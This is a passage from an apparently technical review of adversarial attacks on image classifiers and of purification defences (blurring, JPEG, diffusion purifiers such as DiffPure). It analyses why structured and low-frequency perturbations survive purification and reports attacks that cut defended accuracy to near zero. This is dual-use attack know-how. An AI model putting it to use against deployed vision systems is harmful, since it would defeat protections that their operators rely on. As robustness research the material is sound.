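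Accuracy under a weak attack favours light purifiers, but measuring points lost instead favours heavy ones. A purifier that turned every picture the same uniform grey would lose no points to any attack. The 11-pixel blur comes close to this, losing only 1.4 points to PGD from a clean accuracy of 21.35%. A fair comparison would first adjust the purifiers to the same clean accuracy.

### Most of the pictures were not perturbed

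Clean accuracy matters even more because Torchattacks returns the original picture when the search fails. If Cha and colleagues used the library unmodified, only the 40.25% of pictures on which the attack succeeded carried a perturbation, and the purifiers received the other 60% clean.

All the lost accuracy must then come from the fooled pictures. Among these, the attack lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points with the blur defence ($8.01/40.25$), 26 with NCIS and 48 with JPEG.

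The published totals don't establish whether JPEG or the blur repaired more of the pictures on which the attack succeeded. JPEG hardly affects clean pictures, so about 38 points of its 58.81% come from pictures on which the attack failed. The remaining 20.8 points are repairs, or 52% of the pictures on which it succeeded. The blur spoils some clean pictures, and its repair rate depends on which ones. It repaired 43% if it spoils none of the pictures that withstood the attack, and 61% if it spoils the same share of those pictures as of the ones that didn't.

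### Stopping at the first success

PGD runs all ten steps even if the classifier misclassifies the image after the first. Square Attack in Torchattacks stops modifying an image as soon as the correct class no longer has the highest score, so the resulting image may lie just across the decision boundary.

Suppose PGD leaves the correct class 12 points behind the top-scoring class, and Square Attack leaves it 0.1 points behind. A transformation that shifts the gap by half a point in a random direction never restores the correct label for the PGD image, but it does for the Square Attack image about half the time, without removing any of the perturbation.

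This probably explains much of JPEG's success. At quality 90, JPEG leaves both static and squares largely intact, yet it repaired about half of the Square Attack pictures. JPEG reached only 1.63% against AutoAttack at the same 8/255 budget, so the smaller budget is not the reason. The simple transformations that made NCIS look weak may have scored well because the attack stopped early.

If early stopping makes these pictures so easy to repair, a blur that removed the perturbation should have lost almost nothing. It lost 20 points among the fooled pictures, so some of the perturbation may well have survived, as the structure explanation predicts.

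### Comparing the attacks at equal budgets

The main L-infinity comparison gives PGD twice the budget of Square Attack, but the AutoAttack test uses 8/255 for both AutoAttack and Square Attack. At that budget, both purifiers kept more accuracy against Square Attack than against AutoAttack, a suite that also uses gradients. Robust accuracy with the blur was 55.31% against Square Attack and 51.88% against AutoAttack. With NCIS, it was 58.52% and 52.98%, respectively.

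But AutoAttack fooled the undefended network on every picture, and Square Attack on only about half of those it had classified correctly. Per fooled picture, Square Attack did slightly more damage:

| Purifier | Accuracy lost among pictures AutoAttack fooled | Accuracy lost among pictures Square Attack fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated blur | 15 points | 20 points |
| NCIS | 20 points | 26 points |

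The difference is in the direction that the structure explanation predicts, but it could have another cause. Pictures attacked successfully within 300 queries are the easiest to attack, so they may stay misclassified even when less of the perturbation remains after denoising.

The L2 results are the study's best evidence for structure. Square Attack fooled the undefended network on far fewer pictures than PGD did, but it was the stronger attack once a purifier was added. With the blur, accuracy fell by 11.8 points under Square Attack and only 2.7 under PGD. With NCIS, it fell by 13.0 points under Square Attack and 4.7 under PGD.

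Even there, the perturbations may have differed in size. The L2 PGD attack had a budget of 5 but a step size of 0.1, so if it took ten steps, like the other attacks, it could move at most 1.0 from its starting point. Square Attack rescales its perturbation to the full budget at every step. The blur may therefore have been tested on much smaller perturbations from PGD than from Square Attack.

Two other gradient-based attacks, neither of which uses squares, were far more effective against the blur than Square Attack was. At 16/255, MI-FGSM, which carries momentum from one step to the next, cut robust accuracy to 24.28% with the blur and 39.05% with NCIS. DI-FGSM, which varies the input before computing each gradient, cut it to 22.28% and 33.29%. The noise from these attacks may be less balanced than PGD's, though Cha and colleagues reported no patch means for either, or the attacks may just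 be stronger.

### When the attacker knows about the purifier

Plain PGD can also defeat the blur if the attacker takes the purifier into account. In the random-tenth test, which added noise to each input, this cut robust accuracy from 44.46% to 7.90%. The attacker computes gradients as if the purifier had changed nothing. Wang and colleagues explain that this approximation works on simple filters and JPEG because they change clean pictures very little.

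As in the two-pixel example, an attacker who accounts for the averaging can find a perturbation that survives it. The perturbations in the patch measurements averaged out because the attack was not designed to prevent that.

In the 2024 supplement, the robust accuracy of NCIS without added noise similarly fell from 48.06% to 8.72% under the same shortcut, and to 1.29% when the attacker used exact gradients. Adding noise at each pass raised the latter two figures to about 40% and 38%, but the noise may also have weakened the attack. With the same amount of noise, NRP had higher robust accuracy against exact gradients (47.83%) than against purifier-blind PGD (38.04%). An attacker with exact gradients could have reused the purifier-blind perturbations, so the exact-gradient attack was not at full strength.

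### Later tests of smoothing

Later work on smoothing does not measure the effect of squares separately. *ZeroPur* (2024) uses blurring to move attacked pictures back towards natural ones, and reports 75.96% robust accuracy against AutoAttack without any training. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, but the score combines results from several attacks. *ZeroPur* also describes a version of DI-FGSM as inherently resistant to blurring, which fits the low scores Cha and colleagues found.

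*PuriDefense* (2024) ran Square Attack separately on CIFAR-10, but the attacker queried the defended system. Some simple transformations made the attack's search converge faster than with no defence. Because that attacker can choose squares that still work after the transformation, the result does not show how well a purifier removes squares chosen without the purifier in place.

### A controlled version

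Cha and colleagues never changed the structure of a perturbation while keeping the rest of the attack the same. Square Attack and PGD produce perturbations with different structures, but they also differ in what the attacker can see, when the search stops, how many images they fool and, in the main comparison, the budget.

A cleaner test would compare two of the variants that Andriushchenko and colleagues built, one using squares with a single sign per colour channel and the other using squares with a random sign for every value. A researcher could run both on the same pictures at 8/255, starting from random noise instead of stripes, with enough queries for both to succeed. Each search would continue until the wrong class led by a fixed margin.

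The researcher would also need to match the purifiers' clean accuracies, for example by using fewer blur passes or a lower JPEG quality. They would then count repairs only among pictures for which both attack variants had fooled the classifier and the clean version was still classified correctly after purification.

If structure is the cause, the blur should repair fewer of the uniform squares than of the random-sign ones, and the gap should widen as the squares grow from 1 pixel to 9. Bit-depth reduction is a useful control because it rounds each value separately, so any large gap there would have to come from something other than averaging.

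## Experiments that vary the frequency of the perturbation

Square Attack and PGD differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of structure. Sharma et al. and Guo et al. kept the attack largely the same and changed the frequencies it could use. A low-frequency perturbation varies smoothly, so neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts, much as they do inside one of Square Attack's squares.

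### Four masks of the same size

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know why low-frequency attacks work. The frequencies themselves might matter, or the attacker might simply have fewer values to search. They therefore built four masks that each keep the same number of DCT coefficients and set the rest to zero. On a picture 299 pixels wide, one setting keeps $128^2 = 16{,}384$ coefficients per colour channel:

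- The low mask keeps the lowest 128 frequencies in each direction.
- The high mask removes the lowest $q$ frequencies in each direction and keeps the rest. To keep the right number, $q = \sqrt{299^2 - 128^2}$, or about 270.
- The middle mask removes equal numbers of low and high coefficients. It keeps those whose higher frequency, horizontal or vertical, lies between about 191 and 230.
- The random mask picks about 29 frequencies and keeps every coefficient that has one of them in either direction.

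They also tried 256, 64 and 32 frequencies per direction. These settings produce very different textures. The table shows the shortest wave that each low mask lets through. The last column shows how much of the perturbation would remain after the seven-pass blur that Cha and colleagues used, assuming the perturbation's energy is spread evenly over the coefficients the mask keeps.

| Frequencies kept per direction | Share of coefficients | Shortest wave | Size left after seven blurs |
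|---|---|---|---|
| 299 (all) | 100% | 2 pixels | 16% |
| 256 | 73.3% | 2.3 pixels | 19% |
| 128 | 18.3% | 4.7 pixels | 37% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 9.3 pixels | 68% |
| 32 | 1.1% | 18.7 pixels | 89% |

A "low-frequency" perturbation at the 128 setting would still lose most of its size in that blur.

### The winning denoiser made no difference

Sharma and colleagues used MI-FGSM, the momentum attack that had won the attack track of a NeurIPS 2017 contest. They ran it on 1,000 pictures with a budget of 16/255 and one or ten steps. For targeted attacks, they used 32/255 and ten steps.

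Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. The contest's four best defences had each put a preprocessing step in front of a group of networks that included this one, but Sharma and colleagues put each step in front of this network alone. The winning entry used HGD, the denoiser trained on gradient-based attacks. The second resized and padded the picture at random, the third sheared, shifted, zoomed and rotated it, and the fourth applied a median filter.

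The attacker computed each perturbation on the network without its purifier, so the perturbations were not tailored to the defence. Low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones, averaged over the four defences. They succeeded as often against HGD as against the same network with no denoiser.

The result also held for targeted attacks, which makes it more convincing. A targeted attack has to make the classifier output one particular class out of 1,000, so a denoiser that removed even part of the perturbation should have lowered the success rate.

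This result is much better evidence than the Square Attack result for the third step of the argument from structure, because the attack, the budget and the network stayed the same and the perturbation that was unlike the denoiser's training examples got past the denoiser.

The average over all four defences is harder to interpret, because two of them are not denoisers. Shifting a picture removes hardly any of the perturbation, but it can misalign fine detail with the fixed grid on which the network samples the picture. Static has no correlation with a copy of itself shifted by one pixel, while a perturbation limited to the lowest 32 frequencies still has a correlation of 0.72 after a shift of four pixels. Smooth perturbations therefore change less under small shifts, which may be why they beat the second and third defences.

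### Low frequencies or a smaller search

The low mask beat the other three in every setting. The smaller search does not explain this, because the high, middle and random masks keep the same number of coefficients and generally did worse than no mask. Smoothing the perturbation with a Gaussian filter, or shrinking and enlarging it, gave results similar to the low mask's.

Guo and colleagues got the same result without any search. They added random noise of a fixed L2 size to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often a ResNet-50's prediction changed. It changed most often with noise from the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which is 1/64 of the coefficients, and least often with noise from the full range.

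The low frequencies must contain a higher density of adversarial directions, because the smaller size of the space cannot explain why random guesses there succeed more often. A random direction within a randomly chosen small space is a random direction in the full space, so a single guess is no more likely to succeed.

A similar calculation applies to attackers who estimate the gradient from scores. Suppose the attacker samples $m$ random directions from a space of $k$ coefficients, and this space holds a share $s$ of the gradient's energy. The estimate $\hat{g}$ then lines up with the true gradient $g$ roughly as

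$$\cos^2(\hat{g}, g) \approx \frac{s\,m}{m+k}$$

If the picture has $N$ colour values, a randomly chosen space holds a share of about $k/N$ of the gradient. When $m$ is much smaller than $k$, the result is about $m/N$, whatever the size of the space. The attacker gains only by choosing a space that holds a share larger than $k/N$.

Attacks can restrict their search to spaces other than low frequencies. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) builds its search space from the gradient components that explanation methods identify as important, which also makes score-based and label-only attacks more efficient.

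### How many queries smooth noise saves

Guo and colleagues modified NES, the score-based attack that averages random directions, to sample those directions only from the lowest half of the frequencies along each image axis. For targeted attacks, the median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444, and the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. By the formula above, this saving of about half would be consistent with a gradient that has half its energy in the lowest quarter of the coefficients.

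They also modified the boundary attack, in which the attacker sees only labels. The attack starts from a noisy picture that the network already misclassifies. At each step, the attacker makes a random sideways move, then a move towards the original picture, and keeps the result if the network still misclassifies it. With low-frequency noise, the median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128.

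Frequency explains only part of that saving. The original attack uses two queries per step and the modified one uses one, so the number of steps fell from about 2,010 to 1,128. The modified attack also chose the best frequency range for each picture. Perturbations could have an L2 size of up to 12.3 and still count as successes, which is more than twice the budget that Cha and colleagues used.

This attack got past JPEG compression at quality 75 and 3-bit colour reduction only when its noise was low-frequency. With that noise, it reduced the average squared error per colour value to about 0.001 against both defences within 30,000 queries, which again corresponds to an L2 size of about 12.3. The attacker was querying the defended system, so this does not show that a perturbation computed without the defence would survive it.

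*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which designs perturbations to protect photographs from deepfake generators, found by direct measurement that JPEG compression at quality 50 kept at least 95% of the signal in the constant and low-frequency terms but only 56.5% of the high-frequency energy.

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, made a similar change to the boundary attack using Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics. This raised the share of targeted attacks that succeeded within 15,000 queries from 33% to 57% on an undefended Inception v3. Concentrating the noise on regions where the current picture differed most from the original raised the share only to 44%.

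They also tried pure guessing against the five best defended models in a 2018 contest, with 1,000 queries per image. Replacing independent noise with Perlin noise cut the median L2 size of the perturbations from 11.15 to 4.28. The winning defences they knew of mostly relied on adversarial training rather than denoising, so smooth noise can have an advantage even against models that don't denoise their inputs.

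Attackers still restrict their noise to low frequencies. The score-based attack *GSBA$^K$* (2025) samples its noise from the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction, which is 6.25% of the coefficients.

### Where the advantage disappears

Restricting perturbations to low frequencies does not help attackers with gradients when the network is undefended. Sharma and colleagues found that the low-frequency mask did worse than no mask on the undefended network NASNet. It also did not help perturbations transfer from one undefended network to another. Consistent with this, low- and high-frequency PGD had nearly equal success rates in *Same Answer, Different Representations*.

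Guo and colleagues tested how restricting perturbations to low frequencies affects CW, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. Using only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, CW still had a 100% success rate, but the L2 size of its perturbations rose from about 2.0 to 3.2. With the lowest 1/32, the success rate fell to 56%.

The reduction in queries on undefended networks is consistent with this, because only an attacker without gradients needs queries to find the fine detail.

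Adversarial training changes how well low-frequency perturbations work compared with unrestricted ones. Against the adversarially trained network with no added defence, low-frequency perturbations were more effective with one step and in the targeted test, but not with ten untargeted steps, when the unrestricted attack already succeeded consistently. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the training reduced the network's weaknesses mainly outside the low frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found consistent evidence in newer networks, where PGD perturbations relied more on middle frequencies for an ordinary ImageNet transformer than for an adversarially trained one.

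The low mask also failed to help on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. The table shows success rates against an adversarially trained network for attacks with ten steps and a budget of 8/255.

| Frequencies kept per direction | Computed on the network itself | Computed on another adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% |
| 24 | 48.1% | 33.1% |
| 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% |
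| 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% |

Sharma and colleagues think such small pictures have too narrow a range of frequencies for the distinction to matter. Another possible reason is that the mask may remove detail without moving the attack to different frequencies, since Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network already lean towards low ones. The test also had no preprocessing step, so it doesn't show whether smooth perturbations survive purification on small pictures.

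On ImageNet, low-frequency perturbations with an L-infinity budget of 16/255 were visible when the mask kept 128 frequencies or fewer, although they did not change what a person would say the picture showed. Two perturbations with the same L-infinity budget can therefore differ in how noticeable they are. A defender who cares only about invisible perturbations could reasonably allow smooth ones a smaller budget, and Sharma and colleagues' results do not establish how much of the low-frequency advantage would then remain.

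### Tests on newer defences

Recent experiments include stronger classifiers but mostly test adversarial training rather than denoising. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) reported the largest advantage, using perturbations built from Gabor functions, short waves that each have a position, a direction and a frequency. They computed attacks on one defended ImageNet network and applied them to others. The defences combined adversarial training with methods such as smoothing or suppressing weak internal signals.

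The Gabor attack succeeded 63.4% of the time, against 30.9% for AutoAttack, but the two attacks had different perturbation budgets. AutoAttack could change each colour value by at most 4/255, while the Gabor attack had a set of allowed perturbations with the same total volume but a different shape. Such a set can extend far beyond the usual limit in some directions, so some pixels may change by more than 4/255. A Fourier-based version of PGD with the 4/255 limit succeeded 32.1% of the time, barely more than AutoAttack.

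*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) attacks commercial models that answer questions about pictures. Before each step, the attack weakens the gradient's high frequencies by multiplying each coefficient by $(1-d)^p$, where $d$ runs from 0 for the constant term to 1 for the highest frequency. The attack outperforms earlier ones on every closed model tested, but it also uses a new loss, so the filter may explain only part of the improvement.

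Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, ran a more controlled test with an attacker who sees only labels. They kept the search fixed and changed the pattern it started from. One of the searches flips the signs of long runs of consecutive values, so a uniform shift of the whole picture turns into long runs with the same sign, while static stays static. Within 500 queries, the uniform start succeeded on 45.0% of pictures against an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, and Gaussian static on 16.5%. On an undefended transformer, the rates were 75.5% and 52.5%.

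The gap depends heavily on the search, though. Liu and colleagues' search follows the runs of same-sign values in the starting pattern. With it, Gaussian static reached 42.0% on the defended network and a mostly low-frequency pattern reached 47.0%, a difference of only ten of the 200 pictures tested. On the undefended transformer, switching from static to the low-frequency pattern raised the rate from 70.5% to 85.5%. Sharma and colleagues' results would suggest the opposite if they applied to label-only attacks.

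### From smooth waves to squares

Square Attack's perturbations are made of squares rather than smooth waves, so these results apply to it only to the extent that squares behave like low frequencies, which depends on their width. In the toy pattern of tiles with random signs, about 83% of the energy lies in the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction when the tiles are 20 pixels wide, but only about 22% when they are 4 pixels wide.

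Liu and colleagues compared smooth patterns and squares as random guesses by measuring, for each starting pattern, how large the perturbation had to be before an undefended ResNet-50 changed its prediction. The wave pattern follows the picture's mix of frequencies, which is mostly low, and then keeps only the signs.

| Starting pattern | Average L2 size needed |
|---|---|
| Gaussian static | 49.4 |
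| Uniform static | 49.7 |
| Random coloured squares | 35.1 |
| Mostly low-frequency waves | 28.9 |

Squares therefore share much of the advantage of smooth waves on an undefended network. A uniform shift of the whole picture, which is the lowest frequency, did much worse than static, needing an average L2 size of 115 or 148 depending on how the attack measured it. Guo and colleagues likewise got the best results from a range of low frequencies, not from the very lowest alone.

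Liu and colleagues did not include a denoiser in their comparison. To test whether squares get past HGD as smooth waves do, a researcher could repeat Sharma and colleagues' experiment with the same momentum attack and a fifth restriction that forces the perturbation to be constant within tiles. Varying the tile width would show how large a square has to be before the denoiser stops removing it.

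## Diffusion purification and structured perturbations

The purifiers described so far work directly on the attacked picture. A diffusion purifier first adds noise several times stronger than the perturbation, then removes noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures from pure static. If the added noise covers the attacker's pattern, it should not matter whether that pattern was static or squares. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, which introduced the purifier DiffPure, presents such methods as making no assumption about the form of the attack.

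### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure shrinks the contrast of the attacked picture $x_a$ slightly and adds Gaussian noise $z$, drawn independently for every colour value:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z$$

The defender chooses a time $t^*$ between 0 and 1. As $t^*$ rises, $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0, so the picture shrinks and the noise grows. The important quantity is the noise relative to the shrunken picture, $s = \sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$. For L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses $t^* = 0.1$. With the usual noise schedule, $\alpha$ is then about 0.90 and $s$ is about 43 of the 255 colour levels, more than five times a perturbation of 8 levels. On ImageNet, $t^* = 0.15$ gives about 66 levels.

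The purifier then runs time backwards from $t^*$ to 0 in small steps:

$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\left[x + 2 s_\theta(x,t)\right]dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}$$

Here $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the forward process added noise. The network $s_\theta$ estimates which change would make the picture more probable, given how noisy it still is. Researchers call it a score function, but it is unrelated to the scores a classifier returns. The last term adds a little noise at every step. Purifying a CIFAR-10 picture takes 100 steps of size 0.001.

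Diffusion purifiers fit the second step of the argument from structure because their networks learn from photographs with added Gaussian noise, which has no spatial structure.

The fresh noise strongly affects test results. With a deterministic reverse process, DiffPure's robust accuracy under whole-pipeline AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although its clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%. Much of the measured robustness therefore seems to come from the purifier's unpredictability rather than from thorough removal of the perturbation.

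### Choosing the noise level

A diffusion purifier must add enough noise to remove the perturbation without erasing the object. In *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) measured this trade-off on a forerunner of DiffPure. Their purifier adds noise only once, then follows the network's denoising direction, and averages the classifier's outputs over ten runs. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The whole-pipeline attack approximates the purifier's gradient.

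| Added noise, in levels | No attack | Purifier-blind PGD | Whole-pipeline attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 93.35% | 66.94% | 6.08% |
| 26 | 93.09% | 87.13% | 41.06% |
| 64 | 86.14% | 83.93% | 70.01% |
| 102 | 77.41% | 75.80% | 69.67% |

Of these settings, 26 levels works best against an attacker who ignores the purifier. If the attacker takes the purifier into account, the defender has to raise this to 64, which lowers clean accuracy by seven points.

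Two theorems about DiffPure address the same choice. The first shows that the distributions of clean and attacked pictures can only move closer together as the noise grows. It gives no figure for how close they are at $t^*$. The second limits how far the purified picture $\hat{x}$ can end up from the clean one, with high probability:

$$\|\hat{x}-x\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2 + C s + \gamma K$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $C$ grows with the number of colour values, $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$, and $K$ limits the size of the network's corrections. For CIFAR-10 at $t^* = 0.1$, the first term is at most 443 levels and the second is roughly 3,500. The bound would hold even if the purifier removed nothing.

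The proof separates the network's corrections from the rest of the reverse process. Without those corrections, the process returns the perturbation at its original size with added noise, so any removal must come from the network.

### The added noise treats all patterns alike

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily a sample reveals which of two distributions it came from. It is zero when the distributions are identical. After noising, the clean picture and its attacked copy are the centres of two Gaussian clouds of the same width. For such clouds the divergence is the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance:

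$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\|\sqrt{\alpha}\,x-\sqrt{\alpha}\,(x+\delta)\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)} = \frac{\alpha\|\delta\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2s^2}$$

The formula depends only on the L2 size of the perturbation. Rearranging the perturbation's values or flipping their signs doesn't change that size, so static, stripes and tiles that all move every pixel by 8 levels give the same result.

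On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values and $s$ at 43 levels, that result is about 52, so someone who knew the original and the perturbation could tell the two noisy versions apart almost every time. At DiffPure's setting, then, the noise hides a full-budget perturbation from a denoiser that isn't given its pattern, but does not erase it.

The formula applies to one picture and its attacked copy. The first theorem describes whole populations of clean and attacked pictures, for which the average of this quantity is only an upper limit. The pattern of the perturbation can matter for populations, because a picture with a slightly brighter wall is easy to confuse with some other clean photograph.

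### Why coarse patterns survive

A perfect denoiser would weigh closeness to its input against how natural the result looks. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, a study presented at NeurIPS in 2025, cite a formula for this:

$$\Pr(\hat{x}\mid x_a) \propto p(\hat{x})\,\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha\|\hat{x}-x_a\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

where $p$ is the density of natural pictures. Suppose the denoiser has to choose between the clean original and the attacked copy. Averaged over the added noise, it favours the original only if

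$$\log p(x) - \log p(x+\delta) > \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2s^2}$$

The right-hand side is again the KL divergence, which is the same for every pattern of a given L2 size. The left-hand side is the loss of naturalness, which depends heavily on the pattern. Static makes a photograph much less natural, but a large, faint square makes it only a little less natural because photographs are full of regions that differ slightly in colour.

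A worked example from the DiffPure paper puts numbers on this. It treats the data as a single Gaussian number with natural variance $V$, and serves there to check the gradient calculation. Rearranged, its formula gives the share of a perturbation that comes through purification on average:

$$\text{share surviving} = \frac{V}{V+s^2}$$

Noise has the same variance at every frequency, but in photographs the variance of a wave grows roughly with the square of its wavelength. At some wavelength the two are equal and half of the perturbation survives. Longer waves fare better and shorter ones worse:

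| Wavelength, relative to the break-even one | Share surviving |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 6% |
| One half | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice | 80% |
| Four times | 94% |

If colour values typically vary by 50 to 60 levels within a picture, the break-even wavelength is four to five pixels for DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting and seven to nine for its ImageNet setting. Doubling the noise doubles this wavelength. A defender can therefore add enough noise to put a larger square below the break-even point, but that noise also removes real image content of the same size.

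With noise of 43 levels, an 8-level shift is almost undetectable in a single pixel. Averaging over a square 5 pixels wide reduces the noise to about 9 levels, and averaging over one 20 pixels wide reduces it to about 2, so a shift shared by the whole square becomes easy to measure. A denoiser could recover static just as easily by adding and subtracting pixels in the right pattern, but it could not learn that pattern from natural pictures.

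Real diffusion models are far from Gaussian. They can use edges, textures and whole objects to determine what belongs in a picture, so these figures indicate only a tendency.

Ordinary image damage shows a similar tendency. Yoon and colleagues tested their purifier on CIFAR-10 pictures that had been corrupted but not attacked. It raised accuracy from 42.37% to 84.68% on pictures with added noise, but lowered it from 86.23% to 77.98% on pictures with snow, frost, fog or altered brightness. The purifier also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, which accounts for much of that fall, so it apparently did little or nothing to repair the weather effects. Yoon and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of these corruptions, which no perturbation budget limits, so pattern may not be the whole cause. The DiffPure paper also acknowledges that its method cannot defend against colour-related corruptions,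 and a uniform square is a local colour shift, though a much fainter one.

### Results against Square Attack

In published tests, diffusion purifiers have little difficulty with large squares, although the reasoning above implies that they should struggle. *Purify++* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) improved on DiffPure by using a different noise schedule, which preserves the image's contrast, and by tuning the amount of fresh noise. The table compares both purifiers' results against Square Attack with their results against gradient-based attacks.

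| Purifier and budget | No attack | Purifier-blind AutoAttack | Square Attack | Whole-pipeline gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 89.02% | 89.58% | 85.42% | 70.64% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.03% | 90.37% | 88.02% | 78.58% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 67.79% | 67.01% | 62.88% | 40.93% |
| Purify++, CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 92.41% | 91.29% | 91.21% | 83.33% |
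| Purify++, CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 92.29% | 91.28% | 91.80% | – |

The results in the last column are not directly comparable because the attacks differed. DiffPure was tested against AutoAttack with gradients computed through the purifier, while Purify++ was tested against a weaker attack that approximates those gradients. DiffPure's accuracy against that weaker attack was 81.40%.

Neither paper states a query budget for Square Attack. DiffPure's evaluation used AutoAttack's default settings, which allow 5,000 queries. The attacker appears to have queried the purifier and classifier together, since the test was meant to check for gradient masking. Without the purifier, Square Attack reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0.33% in the L-infinity test, so the attack was working.

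Square Attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy by three to five points, while the gradient attack on the whole pipeline lowered it by 12 to 27. If "worse" in the fourth step of the argument from structure means lower robust accuracy against Square Attack than against gradient-based attacks, diffusion purifiers are a counterexample, because they train on unstructured noise yet lose less accuracy to Square Attack.

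They are a weaker counterexample to the third step, the claim that a perturbation survives if it breaks the purifier's assumption. The purifier's randomness disturbs the score comparisons the search depends on, so the attack may have failed to find good squares. The purifier-blind column doesn't settle this either, because AutoAttack tries Square Attack only on pictures that withstand its gradient-based attacks, and on an undefended network almost none do.

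The squares were also small on CIFAR-10. With AutoAttack's defaults, they are at most 5 pixels wide after the first tenth of the run, which is close to the size at which the rough calculation predicts partial removal. Squares can be larger on ImageNet, where Square Attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 4.9 points, compared with 3.6 on CIFAR-10, despite a smaller perturbation budget. With 512 test images, that difference could be due to chance.

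Yoon and colleagues ran SPSA, a score-based attack that estimates the gradient from random directions with independent signs, but did not use Square Attack in their main tests. Nothing in SPSA favours structured perturbations. With 1,280 queries, it reduced their purifier's accuracy to 80.80% when the purifier added noise and to 47.6% when it did not. Without added noise, accuracy under the approximate gradient attack was 76.87%.

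A score-based attack can therefore defeat a purifier decisively without using square-shaped perturbations. SPSA measures how the real purifier responds, while the gradient attack relies on a crude approximation of it. In other comparisons, some of the apparent advantage of structure may come from querying the real system.

### Voting over purified copies

Because the purifier is random, the same picture can get different labels on different runs. Most early tests purified the final attacked picture once and counted the result. Kassis and colleagues argue that the result of a single run depends on chance as much as on robustness, since an attacker can often submit the same picture again.

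They use two stricter measures. Under the worst-case measure, the attack succeeds if any of several purified copies gets the wrong label. Under majority voting, the defender classifies all the copies and returns the most common label.

Suppose there are two classes and nine copies, and each copy independently has a 70% chance of getting the right label. All nine are right 4% of the time, but the majority is right 90% of the time. If the attack lowers each copy's chance to 30%, the majority is right 10% of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy when a perturbation works on a minority of noise draws, and reduces it when the perturbation works on most of them.

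Kassis and colleagues also found errors in how earlier studies computed gradients through the purifier. Some studies used too few noise samples, and rounding could make the backward calculation use slightly different time steps from the forward one. When they corrected these errors and evaluated a single purified copy of each image, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 48.05%, from 62.11% in an earlier study.

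With ten copies and a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16, accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 was 17.19% by the worst-case measure and 39.45% by majority voting. GDMP, a diffusion purifier that steers the reverse process towards the input image, achieved only 16.8% by majority voting. One plausible reason is that steering towards the input also restores some of the perturbation.

MimicDiffusion takes steering further by starting from pure noise and using the input only as a guide, so no perturbation can pass through the noising step itself. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 92%. When Kassis and colleagues computed gradients through the guidance, its robust accuracy under majority voting over 128 copies was 25.78% on the smaller WideResNet-28-10 and 27.73% on WideResNet-70-16.

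### The low-frequency attack

DiffPure with majority voting still classified more than a third of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack. Kassis and colleagues reasoned that ordinary attacks change individual pixels sharply relative to their neighbours, and that the purifier's noise masks such changes. They therefore adapted a watermark-removal method that spreads each change over neighbouring pixels.

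The attacker changes the picture directly by $\delta$ and passes the result through a chain of filters $F$. An ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere, but here every pixel has its own weights, which the attacker optimises together with $\delta$:

$$\min_{F,\,\delta}\ \ell\big(F(x+\delta),y\big) + c\,\max\big\{\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x,F(x+\delta)\big)-0.05,\ 0\big\}$$

The loss $\ell$ falls as the purified image moves away from its correct class $y$. LPIPS estimates how different two images look by comparing a network's internal responses to them. The second term is zero when this difference is below 0.05 and adds a penalty when it is above.

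The table shows robust accuracy with DiffPure and majority voting, for 256 pictures from each dataset.

| Classifier | AutoAttack | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-10) | 39.45% | 3.13% |
| WideResNet-50-2 (ImageNet) | 29.69% | 0.00% |
| DeiT-S (ImageNet) | 32.81% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the number of copies also changed from 10 to 128, for both the attacker's gradient estimates and the defender's vote. On ImageNet, both numbers stayed the same, at 16 noise samples per gradient and eight copies in the vote, so the comparison there is cleaner.

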